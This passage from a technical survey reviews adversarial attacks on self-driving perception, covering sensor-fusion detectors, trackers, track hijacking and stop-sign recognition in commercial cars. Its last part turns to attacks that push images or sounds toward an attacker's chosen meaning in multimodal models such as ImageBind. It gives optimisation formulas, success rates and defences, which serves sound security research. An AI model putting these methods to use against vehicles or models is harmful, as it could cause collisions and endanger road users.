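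Systems that track other vehicles use similar filters and outlier tests. Hallyburton and colleagues fed a tracker detections of a false car, made with 65 LiDAR points per scan, that seemed to speed towards the victim. The tracker accepted eight of ten attempts in two seconds and predicted a collision about one second later. Each false position was close enough to the previous one to pass the outlier test.

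### NIST's judgement on redundancy

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to attacks on machine learning published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) conclude that having the same information in several modalities does not necessarily make a model more robust when an attacker alters one of them. Developers have to do extra work to benefit from the redundancy, for example by training the model to recognise which input disagrees with the rest.

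The guide also states that combining modalities does not seem to improve adversarial robustness when the model is trained only on clean data. That is too strong as a general rule, because Wang and colleagues' fused detectors outperformed the single-sensor versions after training only on clean data. The more cautious statement about redundancy fits the evidence better. Fusion can make an attack harder, but a developer cannot assume it will stop one.

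Adversarial training may not be practical either. Vassilev and colleagues warn that it could require prohibitive resources as the number of modality combinations grows. They also expect defences designed only for attacks on a single modality to fail against an attacker who alters several at once.

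## Objects that deceive several sensors at once

A camera records the light an object reflects, and a LiDAR records where its surface is. Both measurements depend on the same surface, so an attacker who chooses the object's shape and colours can influence both. This breaks the usual assumption that sensors fail independently.

In the general attack problem for several inputs, the attacker chose each change δᵢ separately. Here, every change follows from a single object S. If R_cam turns the object into pixels and R_lid turns it into LiDAR points, the attacker looks for the shape that solves

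min over S of the average over t of [ C_cam(R_cam(t(S))) + C_lid(R_lid(t(S))) ], subject to ‖S − S₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

C_cam and C_lid are the detectors' confidence that the object is present, t sets its distance and angle, S₀ is the unmodified object, and ε limits how far any point on its surface may move. PGD can solve this problem if gradients can pass from both detectors back to the object.

### A traffic cone that neither sensor detects

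Cao and colleagues changed only the object's shape, because strange colours would attract attention. A dent moves the LiDAR points and alters the object's outline and shading in the camera image.

Two steps in a real system block the gradient. The first is sensing, which physical devices carry out, so the team replaced them with differentiable simulations. The second occurs in LiDAR detectors, which sort points into cells and compute features such as the number of points in each cell. If a cell is 1 m wide and a point lies 0.2 m from its centre, moving the point slightly doesn't change the count, so the gradient is zero. The count drops by one when the point crosses the edge, 0.5 m from the centre.

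Cao and colleagues replaced this jump with a smooth curve. Along each axis, a point at distance d from the centre of a cell of width L counts as

w(d) = ½ − ½ · tanh(μ(d − L/2)),

where μ sets the steepness. Multiplying the weights for the three axes gives the point's share in the cell, and adding up the shares gives the count. If the curve is too gentle, the counts are wrong, and if it is too steep, the gradient almost vanishes again. Making it ten times gentler cut the attack success rate from 100% to 75%, and making it ten times steeper cut it to 60%.

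Cao and colleagues attacked detectors from Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, which use decision-level fusion. They counted an attack as successful only if the camera detector and the LiDAR detector both missed the object. If both miss it, no rule for combining their detections can recover it.

| Test | Ordinary object | Adversarial object |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recorded scenes, both sensors | Detected in all | Missed in 91% to 100% |
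| Apollo in a driving simulator, 30 km/h | 0 collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |
| Full-size printed cube, LiDAR only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Printed cone at 1:6.67 scale, both sensors | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Detected at 2 of 20 positions |

In the recorded scenes, the attack always hid traffic cones and benches, and it hid toy cars 91% to 97% of the time. It moved no point on an object's surface more than 2 cm along any axis. Random dents of about the same size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the optimisation accounts for nearly all of the effect. Averaging over positions during the search raised the success rate from about 80% to 96% at distances of 5 to 35 metres from the car.

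The physical evidence is more limited. The full-size test covered only LiDAR. The miniature test covered both sensors, but its 20 positions correspond to a patch of road 40 cm across and about 3 metres ahead of the car. Cao and colleagues put the braking distance at 40 km/h at 7 metres, so a car that detected the cone until it was 3 metres away would already have had time to brake. Only the simulator showed the cone going undetected throughout a car's approach.

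Simple defences helped somewhat. Smoothing the camera and LiDAR data with a median filter lowered the attack's success rate to 66% without affecting the detection of ordinary cones. The attack did not adapt to the filter, so an adaptive attack would probably succeed more often. Retraining the camera detector on adversarial objects lowered the success rate to 69% for benches.

### One textured object for many cars

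In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) took on the harder task of designing an object that sits on a car's roof and hides the whole car. They used the same object for every car in a dataset and optimised its colours as well as its shape. The target model, MMF, uses feature-level fusion and projects image features into 3D space to merge them with LiDAR features.

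To find out which sensor caused the failures, Tu and colleagues optimized the object using gradients from only one sensor's branch of the network at a time, while the object still appeared in both inputs. The table shows how many previously detected cars the detector then missed on KITTI and on XENITH, a larger collection of drives in North American cities.

| Detector and attack | KITTI | XENITH |
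|---|---|---|
| Camera and LiDAR, random object | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Camera and LiDAR, optimised through LiDAR | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Camera and LiDAR, optimised through camera | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Camera and LiDAR, optimised through both | 32.8% | 43.2% |
| LiDAR-only detector, optimised through LiDAR | 31.9% | 23.8% |

Adding a camera made the detector much more resistant to an attack through LiDAR but allowed a stronger attack through the image. On XENITH, the fused detector was more vulnerable to a rooftop object than the LiDAR-only one. Optimising the attack through both sensors was barely more effective there than attacking through the camera alone. Joint optimisation matters more against decision-level fusion, where a detection by either sensor may be enough to reveal the object.

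These rates are far below those for the traffic cone, but the tasks differ. Cao and colleagues optimised a small object for each scene and only had to hide the object itself. Tu and colleagues counted a car as missed unless a predicted box overlapped it by more than 0.7 (shared area divided by combined area), so some "hidden" cars may still have had a rough box around them.

The rooftop object also created false detections far away. Points at very different distances can lie close together in the image. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide and 60 m away covers only 21 pixels. If the fusion step slightly mismatches LiDAR points and pixels, it can attach image features from the rooftop object to points tens of metres behind it. Small mismatches are normal because a LiDAR scans continuously while a camera captures a single instant. In their survey of embodied AI, Li and colleagues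 cite the DejaVu attack, which exploits this dependence on timing. Delaying the LiDAR data by one frame cut the mAP of a fused detector by 88.5%.

Adversarial training with the rooftop object, combined with a denoising step in the image branch, lowered the share of missed cars on XENITH from 43.2% to 3.6%. The share of attacks that created false detections fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%, probably because the matching errors remained. Average precision on clean data fell by less than one percentage point. Wang and colleagues saw a much larger loss when they trained a fused model against changes to the whole image, but the defended model was tested only against the type of object used in its training.

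### What radar adds

An object on a car's roof does little to hide that car from a vehicle that has radar as well as a camera and LiDAR. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested such an object in simulation in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*. The camera detected the target car in 1% of cases and the LiDAR in 51%, but the radar detected it every time.

Car radar sends out radio waves and measures the strength of the echo from each distance. It detects an object where the echo exceeds a threshold based on the background noise. An object's colour does not affect the echo. At 77 GHz, the frequency Zhu and colleagues used, the wavelength is about 4 mm, so a smooth metal surface acts like a mirror. If such a surface stands at an angle in front of a car, it deflects part of the signal away from the receiver.

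An attacker can hide a car by blocking only part of it. If the car's echo is four times the detection threshold, removing slightly more than three quarters of the echo's energy is enough. Lowering the threshold would make the attack harder but would also produce false alarms from trees and lamp posts.

Earlier radar attacks transmitted false signals. Some had to be synchronised to within a nanosecond, and others worked only from a fixed distance and angle. A passive reflector avoids both problems. The same object can also carry a colour pattern for the camera and reflect laser pulses back to the LiDAR.

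Zhu and colleagues measured how strongly each property of such a board affects each sensor. Changing its location shifted the detection confidence of all three sensors by 0.81 to 0.94 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing its angle shifted the radar's confidence by 0.65 but that of the other two sensors by no more than 0.15, and colour affected only the camera. The researchers therefore searched for good locations first and then adjusted the other properties. This hid the target car from all three sensors in 94% of simulated cases, compared with 34% for a genetic algorithm that searched over all the properties at once and 1% for random locations.

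They then tested the attack using two boards carried by drones, while a car fitted with real sensors drove towards a parked one. Without the boards, each sensor detected the parked car in at least 97% of frames. With them, all three sensors missed it in 90% of frames. The next table shows how often each sensor detected the parked car at different distances.

| Distance | LiDAR | Camera | Radar | Any sensor |
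|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 5–10 m | 9% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

Radar was the hardest sensor to include in the attack, but it never detected the car once the reflector was in place. These results support a warning from Cao and colleagues, who had suggested radar as an extra safeguard but cautioned that an object's shape could affect it too.

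### Agent-OBJ and attacks without gradients

Most of these attacks assume full knowledge of the detectors. *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses only the bounding boxes and confidence scores that the detectors return. Its object is a figure that resembles a pedestrian, and the attack searches for an effective version by changing a text description of the figure.

1. A language model, Qwen2.5, edits one phrase about the figure's shape or appearance.
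2. Image generators and a 3D reconstruction method turn the text into a figure.
3. A simulator inserts the figure into a camera image and a LiDAR scan, turned to four different angles.
4. A camera-only detector, YOLOv10x, and a camera-LiDAR detector, MambaFusion, process the results.
5. The search keeps the edit if it lowers a combined score and otherwise discards it.

The score counts only confidence above each detector's threshold, because lowering it further has no benefit once the detector misses the object. It also penalises unnatural figures and results that vary between angles. A search of 100 rounds needs 800 queries (100 × 2 detectors × 4 angles).

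Li and colleagues ran the attack on five moments from each of ten nuScenes scenes, with the figure 5 to 15 metres ahead. The table shows how often the detectors missed it.

| Feedback used in the search | Camera detector | Fusion detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, unoptimised figure | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| None, random edits | 14.1% | 35% | 13.9% |
| Camera detector only | 78% | 23% | 20.3% |
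| Fusion detector only | 15% | 87% | 13.7% |
| Both detectors | 68% | 96% | 64% |

A figure optimised against one detector rarely evaded the other, even though both use the camera image. Using feedback from both detectors raised the rate of evading both to 64%. This search also did better against the fusion detector than the fusion-only search did, which suggests that the fusion-only search had not found the best figure it could have.

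The 96% is partly due to how Li and colleagues define a miss. The fusion detector already missed one unoptimised figure in five. A predicted box counts as a detection only if its 3D overlap with the true box exceeds 0.5, so a box 60 cm wide fails if it is off by 20 cm sideways (40 cm shared, 80 cm combined). A car might still brake for a pedestrian reported 20 cm from the true position.

Li and colleagues' figures transferred well without further optimisation. The joint rate was 53.7% with DINO as the camera detector, 66.2% with BEVFusion as the fusion detector, and 58.9% on KITTI, which uses different sensors. With Tu and colleagues' rooftop object, the share of missed cars fell much further between datasets, from 43.2% on XENITH to 12.6% on KITTI. However, Li and colleagues' transfer results lack a baseline for unoptimised figures, so the new detectors might have missed some of the figures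 even if they had not been optimised.

Their comparison with earlier attacks is less reliable. It lists Cao and colleagues' attack as fooling the camera detector 18.6% of the time and both detectors 20.9% of the time, but an attack cannot fool both detectors more often than it fools one of them.

### From simulated objects to real roads

| Study | Object | Fusion tested | Real sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
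| Cao and colleagues | Small object on the road | Decision-level | LiDAR at full size, both in miniature |
| Tu and colleagues | Object on a car roof | One feature-level model | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | Boards near or on a car | Several types | Camera, LiDAR and radar on a car |
| Li and colleagues | Pedestrian figure | Two camera-LiDAR models | None |

Only the traffic cone was tested for how suspicious it looks to people. Cao and colleagues showed rendered road scenes to 105 drivers, and about 60% accepted the adversarial cone as a valid traffic cone, the same share as for an ordinary one. But because about 40% rejected even the ordinary cone, the pictures may have been too unconvincing for a good test.

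The other objects are easier to notice. Tu and colleagues allowed a rooftop object up to 1.6 m wide and 1 m tall, and the attack weakened as they reduced the size. Zhu and colleagues' two boards had a total area of only about a quarter of a square metre, but people would notice drones hovering behind a car. A version disguised as advertising on the car worked about as well, and each sensor detected the car in at most 6% of frames. Li and colleagues judged naturalness by comparing the figure's 3D points with those of real pedestrians, which is weak evidence of how natural it looks to a person. The naturalness requirement also weakened the attack, since dropping it raised the joint success rate from 64% to 80.4%.

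An object must also work from every direction the car may approach from. Zhu and colleagues got similar results from directly behind the target and from either side, at speeds up to 32 km/h. Li and colleagues tested their figures only at the four angles they had used in the search, 90° apart, so the results don't show how well the figures work at angles in between. When they removed the penalty for varying between angles, the joint rate fell to 30.5%.

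Simulations leave out much of what real sensors record. Tu and colleagues did not model shadows, transparency or reflective materials. Agent-OBJ's figure is a cloud of semi-transparent blobs whose colour can change with the viewing angle, and someone would have to make it into a solid object before testing it on a road. Zhu and colleagues reported 94% success in simulation and 90% with real sensors, which suggests that the gap between the two can be small. However, they chose the two real scenes in advance and optimised the boards for them.

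The type of fusion affects how many sensors the attacker has to deceive. Zhu and colleagues attacked six models that fuse sensor data inside a neural network, again in simulation, and none detected the target car more than 10% of the time. They also estimated how much each sensor influenced the result. In a decision-level system the shares were fairly even, at 37% for LiDAR, 35% for the camera and 28% for radar. In BEVFusion, LiDAR had 81% and the camera 19%, and in a camera-radar model called RRPN, radar had 99%. An attacker may therefore need to deceive only the dominant sensor in such a model. Deceiving a less influential sensor can also be enough, since Cheng and colleagues hid a vehicle from two versions of BEVFusion with a camera patch alone.

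## From a wrong detection to a wrong action

If a detector misses a pedestrian in one camera frame, the car may still brake. A tracker links detections from successive frames, and other software then predicts where each object will go, plans a path and controls the steering and brakes. Any of these stages can cancel a brief error or make it last longer.

### How a tracker filters out errors

Most camera-based driving systems use tracking by detection. For every frame, the tracker goes through four steps.

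1. It predicts where each known object should appear, usually with a Kalman filter, the method that also combines GPS and LiDAR positions.
2. It compares the predicted boxes with the new detections. The usual measure is their shared area divided by their combined area, called intersection over union (IoU).
3. It pairs predictions with detections so that the boxes match as well as possible overall.
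4. It updates the position and velocity of each matched object.

Detectors make occasional mistakes, so the tracker waits before accepting a change. It creates a track only after H detections in a row and deletes one only after R frames without a match. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommended setting of 0.2 seconds for H and two seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

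If an attack has a 98% chance of hiding a tracked car in each frame, independently of the other frames, its chance of hiding the car throughout a given run of 60 frames is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. For a second attack with a 90% chance per frame, the figure is 0.2%. Over four seconds, the chance of at least one unbroken run of 60 frames rises to 65% for the first attack, but only to about 1% for the second.

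The 60-frame requirement applies to a car that the tracker already follows. If the attack works from the moment the car comes into view, the attacker only has to prevent an unbroken run of six detections. A detector that still finds the car in 10% of frames, again independently, has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it in all of six given frames.

Some systems also delete tracks much sooner. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives R, the number of missed frames in a row before a track is deleted, as 6 for Baidu Apollo and 5 for Autoware.AI. An attack that hides an object in 90% of frames has a 53% chance of hiding it for a given six frames in a row.

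### Hijacking a track

Jia and colleagues designed an attack that exploits the tracker's memory. It makes the detector report a car slightly to one side of its real position, rather than only hiding it. The tracker matches the false box to the same car and calculates that the car is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the tracker predicts the car in the wrong place and no longer matches the real one to its track.

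The attacker has to choose how far to shift the box. If b is the car's true box, the attack looks for the shift δ that solves

max M(b + δ, track), subject to M ≤ λ and IoU(b + δ, patch) ≥ γ.

M is the mismatch between the false box and the existing track, and λ is the largest mismatch the tracker accepts. The false box must also overlap the adversarial patch by at least γ, because a patch most easily influences nearby detections.

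For example, if a car is 100 pixels wide and a tracker accepts an IoU of at least 0.3, a false box shifted sideways by 50 pixels still matches, with an IoU of 50/150, or 0.33. If a few such boxes leave the track 40 pixels to one side, with a false velocity of 20 pixels per frame, the tracker then predicts that the car will be 60 pixels from its true position. The predicted box's IoU with the real car is 40/160, or 0.25, which is too low to match.

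The false track now lasts for R frames, and the real car has no track until the detector has found it H times. With the recommended settings, a parked car that seems to pull into the road appears to stay there for two seconds, while a vehicle at 40 km/h travels 22 metres. A real car ahead that seems to move out of the way is untracked for only 0.2 seconds after the attack ends, while the vehicle travels 2.2 metres. Raising R makes it harder to hide an object but makes a hijacked track last longer.

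Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 suitable clips, chosen from 100 they had sampled from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of driving videos. In ten clips, the goal was to make a parked car appear to move into the road, and in the other ten, to make a car ahead appear to move out of the way. When the attack altered three frames, it succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only hid the car. Altering a single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave new detections.

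These rates assume that the patch fools the detector in every attacked frame. That is difficult because the patch has to erase one box and create another. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) re-ran the attack against Apollo's tracker, and it succeeded 8.3% of the time with one detector and 24.8% with three others. Depending on how much weight was given to erasing the box versus creating the new one, the box disappeared, barely changed or turned into several boxes.

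Ma and colleagues' version first searches for the best place for the patch, then optimises the two aims in a way that avoids this conflict. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker. Across four detectors and four trackers, the attack succeeded in 98.1% of digital tests and needed 2.8 frames on average. Jia and colleagues had altered only recorded video, but Ma and colleagues also fixed a printed patch, 74 cm square, to the back of a real car. The attack worked in 77.5% of the 40 clips they filmed, more often in sunlight (85%) than inside a parking structure (70%).

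### What newer trackers changed

Some newer trackers also compare what objects look like, and others match detections more reliably. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested two of them on pedestrian videos. The table gives attack success rates for ByteTrack, which uses only position and motion. Each attack could alter up to 20 frames.

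| Test videos | Hiding the person | Hijacking the track | Swapping two tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2DMOT15 | 85.09% | 81.89% | 89.88% |
| MOT17 | 70.35% | 67.53% | 91.06% |
| MOT20 (crowded) | 61.93% | 58.66% | 94.84% |

Hijacking had lost its advantage, since hiding the person worked slightly better. But Ma and colleagues' stronger version of the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time when ByteTrack was following cars, so this result doesn't show that ByteTrack resists hijacking in general.

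Lin and colleagues developed the swapping attack in the last column. It starts when two people overlap in the picture, and makes each detection resemble the other person's track. After about four altered frames, the tracker exchanges their identities, and the error can last until the end of the video. Trackers that store a person's appearance update it with every match, so after a swap they gradually replace it with the wrong person's.

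An attacker can cause a similar error without altering any image. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits the tracker's assumption that people and cars keep a steady velocity from one frame to the next. The attacker moves close to the target and suddenly speeds up or slows down. The tracker's prediction for the attacker then fits the target better, so the tracker gives the target the attacker's identity. A driving system could then predict one pedestrian's path from another's past movements.

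In simulation, optimised movements succeeded every time against SORT, a simple tracker, and up to 93% of the time against five newer ones. Two simpler manoeuvres that a person can perform succeeded up to 45% of the time in real-world trials. Making the detector more robust would not help, because every detection is correct.

Other trackers replace the explicit thresholds and motion model with a learned memory that a neural network carries from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacks these trackers with simulated blur and noise. The score for linking detections to the right object fell by 36 points for MOTR, one such tracker, and by 8 or 9 points for more robust ones. The attacks did more damage in crowded scenes, where trackers depend most on their memory.

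### Stop signs hidden at the wrong distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car drive through a junction. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. They then reproduced those detection rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and controls.

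The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames on average, yet the simulated car stopped correctly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The detector usually found the sign while the car still had room to stop. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack had an average success rate of 53.1%, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker registered it early enough for the car to stop.

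The highest average, 71%, is also misleading. The detector in that test could not detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, but the average counted those distances as attack successes. Over the range that mattered for stopping, the attack's success rate was 33.1%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the car drives at a constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to 1/s², so the sign is small in most of them. The researchers trained the new attacks on this mix of sizes, rather than on all sizes equally as in earlier attacks, and left out distances at which the car could no longer stop.

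This raised the share of runs in which the car passed the stop line from 0% to about 70% on average. At 35 mph, one attack hid the sign in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres, and the car failed to stop in all ten runs. In another test with different tracking thresholds and braking strengths, the redesigned attack still succeeded about 98% of the time. One of those settings kept tracks for 40 missed frames, but that helps little if the tracker never starts a track for the sign.

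Some attacks on pedestrian detection did not need this redesign. An earlier attack, a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer, caused collisions in 60% to 100% of simulated runs at 35 mph, depending on the detector, but in only 0% to 20% at 25 mph. A faster car has to start braking farther away, where these patterns work best. Tracking therefore stops some, but not all, attacks that look strong frame by frame.

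### Commercial cars that remember signs

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four cars from popular brands, all from model years 2023 or 2024. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs. The study reproduced three published attacks (RP₂, SIB and FTE), computing a pattern for each on two public detectors and printing the patterns. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern.

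Only two combinations (6.67%) worked, whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% on other models. Both successful combinations involved the same car, which missed the stop sign in all three runs of each. An attack can therefore work reliably against one commercial system and fail against the others.

The team found that three of the four cars kept signs in memory. They showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking typically keeps an unseen object for at most about three seconds, but these cars kept a sign until they had passed its position.

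A car with this memory needs to recognise the sign only once. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in stretch i. If the stretches are independent, the chance of hiding a real sign throughout is

f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ,

while the chance of making the car memorise a false sign at least once is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ).

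With five stretches and a success rate of 50% in each, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but creates a false one 97% of the time. The next table applies the first formula to white-box attacks on public detectors, using printed stop signs at distances up to 30 metres.

| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
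| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Stop-sign memory cannot explain every failed attack on real cars. All six patterns failed on the only car without it, while the car that two patterns fooled did have it. The attacks may have transferred poorly to the cars' own detectors, which the researchers could not inspect.

The test conditions also made the attacks less likely to succeed. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. At that speed a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, compared with two seconds at 35 mph. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign, an attack with a 90% chance of succeeding in each second hides the sign on 25% of slow approaches (0.9¹³) and 81% of fast ones (0.9²).

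Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only four models, each from a different brand. They also tested only attacks that hide signs. Their formula suggests that false signs would be more dangerous for cars with this memory, but they did not test false signs on a commercial car.

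### Braking, collisions and missed stops

The commercial study measured the dashboard display but not the car's behavior. A closed-loop test lets the system drive, so each action changes what the sensors record next.

Ma and colleagues ran such a test with Apollo in a simulator, at 20 and 40 km/h. When a parked car seemed to move into the road, Apollo made an unnecessary emergency stop in 91.3% of runs. When the car ahead seemed to move away, Apollo hit it in 71.3% of runs. Neither happened without an attack. But the team fed in hijacked tracks modelled on their physical tests instead of showing the patch to a simulated camera. The printed patch made the car ahead seem to move away in only 75% of the filmed clips, so if every simulated run began with a successful hijack, the collision rate for the whole attack would be closer to 53%.

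*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested Transfuser and Interfuser, two end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path or control commands. Both models combine cameras with LiDAR, and the attacks altered only the camera images. One attack simulated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser. The table gives the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every collision or traffic violation.

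| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.24 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.13 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.47 |

Blurring every eleventh frame, or about two frames a second at 20 frames per second, cut Transfuser's score by almost two thirds, even though the other frames and all the LiDAR data were clean. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's better results to its safety controller, which limits risky actions. The same caution made Interfuser so slow that it ran out of time even without an attack.

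The test used a single 1,130-metre route, and one collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, so small differences in score mean little. Results for two other attacks were irregular. Under simulated electromagnetic interference, Interfuser sometimes scored 100, higher than with clean images. The near-total failures under constant blur are convincing, but the test cannot reliably rank the weaker attacks.

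Vehicles that share sensor data give an attacker another way to cause a false reaction. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tests an attack that shifts the reported position of a nearby vehicle. In the CARLA simulator, shifting a vehicle's reported position from the next lane into the victim's path caused false braking on 9 of 12 clear roads. The victim slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h, losing about half its speed in one second. Shifting a stopped vehicle's reported position out of the path delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact.

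Evidence from real vehicles is scarcer. The stereo-camera attack described earlier triggered emergency braking on a real car, and a laser attack made a slow-moving test vehicle drive into an inflatable one. Nguyen and colleagues also cite work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver would have had time to react.

All these results come from researchers' experiments, so they cannot show whether anyone has used such attacks maliciously. Accidents do not show this either. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) cites a fatal Tesla crash in Florida and an Uber test vehicle's collision with a pedestrian in Arizona as evidence that perception needs to be more robust, not as examples of attacks. An attack could also be hard to recognise afterwards, since a laser or a projected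 pattern leaves nothing at the scene.

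## Models that join sound, video and text

A multimodal language model takes sound, images or video with a written question and replies in text. It might summarise a recorded meeting or describe the road ahead of a car. An attacker can do more with such a model than force a wrong label, because its reply can be any text, and some models can also run web searches or send emails.

### How encoders feed a language model

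VideoLLaMA2, an open model that answers questions about videos with sound, works in four steps.

1. An image encoder turns each sampled frame into feature vectors, and an audio encoder does the same for the soundtrack.
2. Small networks called projectors convert these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words.
3. The software joins the converted vectors and the question into one sequence.
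4. The language model reads this sequence and writes its answer token by token.

These models use feature-level fusion. The answer draws on all the inputs at once, so altered sound can outweigh clean video. Gradients can also pass from any word of the answer back to each pixel and sound sample, so projected gradient descent (PGD) works much as it does on an image classifier.

### One vector space for images, sounds and text

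Some encoders place different kinds of input in a single vector space, where a photo of a dog, the sound of barking and the word "dog" lie near each other. Developers create this space by contrastive training. They take a batch of matching pairs, such as images and their captions, and train the encoders to make each image more similar to its own caption than to the others. They usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

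cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ),

where τ sets how much small differences in similarity count.

This loss depends on the gap in similarity between the right caption and the wrong ones. Suppose τ = 0.05 and an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.10 to the only other caption. The right caption then gets 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%, of the total, so the loss is close to zero. Raising both similarities by 0.5 would not change it. Matching inputs can therefore stay fairly far apart, which leaves an attacker room to bring an unrelated pair much closer together than a matching pair.

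For example, suppose the caption "a dog" has the vector (1, 0, 0) and "an orchestra" has the vector (0, 1, 0). A photo of a dog has the vector (0.30, 0.10, 0.95), where the last number stands for features that photos have and captions lack. Its similarity is 0.30 to "a dog" and 0.10 to "an orchestra", so a classifier that picks the closest caption labels the photo correctly. An attacker then alters the pixels slightly, which moves the vector to (0.20, 0.50, 0.84) and changes the similarities to 0.20 and 0.50. The classifier now labels the dog an orchestra, with a higher similarity than the correct caption had before the attack.

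### Adversarial illusions

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, were the first to describe this attack on shared vector spaces. Most earlier attacks on contrastive encoders pushed an input away from its true meaning but gave the attacker no control over where it went. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker choose any target y of another kind, then used PGD to solve

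min over δ of 1 − cos(θ(x + δ), θ(y)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the encoders and x is the original image or sound. They call the result an adversarial illusion.

The main test used ImageBind, Meta's public encoder for images, text, sound and several other inputs. Zhang and colleagues gave each of 100 photos a random caption as its target.

| Photo and caption | Average similarity | Classifier picks this caption |
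|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photo, correct caption | 0.29 | 67% |
| Unaltered photo, random caption | 0.09 | 0% |
| Altered by up to 1/255, random caption | 0.57 | 93% |
| Altered by up to 4/255, random caption | 0.87 | 100% |
| Altered by up to 16/255, random caption | 0.96 | 100% |

Changing each colour value by one brightness step was nearly always enough to produce the false match, and made it about twice as strong as a typical true one.

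The attacker needs to know the encoder but not the system that uses it. Zhang and colleagues gave the vectors of altered photos to BindDiffusion, an image generator they had not used to create the attack. An image classifier assigned 64% of the resulting pictures to the attacker's target. It assigned 42% of the pictures generated from clean photos to the correct label, so the generator followed the false vectors at least as well as the true ones. The target can also be a kind of input that the system does not accept. If an app describes photos aloud but takes no text, an attacker can still alter a photo so that its vector matches that of a written sentence.

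The attack also worked on sound. At a budget of 0.005, it succeeded 13% of the time on ImageBind and 93% of the time on AudioCLIP, another shared encoder. The budget applied to a spectrogram for ImageBind and to the waveform for AudioCLIP, so the gap doesn't show that AudioCLIP is more fragile.

Rejecting pairs with unnaturally high similarity, such as 0.96, would not stop every attack. Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageBind using only queries and changed the classification 98% of the time, even though they stopped at an average similarity of 0.26, slightly below the natural level. Controlling a generator requires higher similarity. At 0.26, the target was never the most likely label for the generated pictures, while at 0.37 it was the most likely label for 38% of them.

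Compressing the altered photos as JPEGs lowered the attack's success rate on ImageBind from 100% to 5%. After Zhang and colleagues included an approximation of JPEG in the optimisation, the attack succeeded 88% of the time on compressed photos. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger form of cleaning, in which a generative model rebuilds the input several times and the results are combined. This cut the success rate on ImageBind to nearly zero. Given the JPEG result, a harder test would let the attacker include the generative model in the optimisation too.

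A robustness certificate would need a limit on the size of the perturbation, and here too a norm is a poor measure of what people notice. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an ℓ∞ change of more than 0.3 leaves a picture looking much the same, while another change of less than 0.3 changes its meaning.

### Attacks through a public encoder

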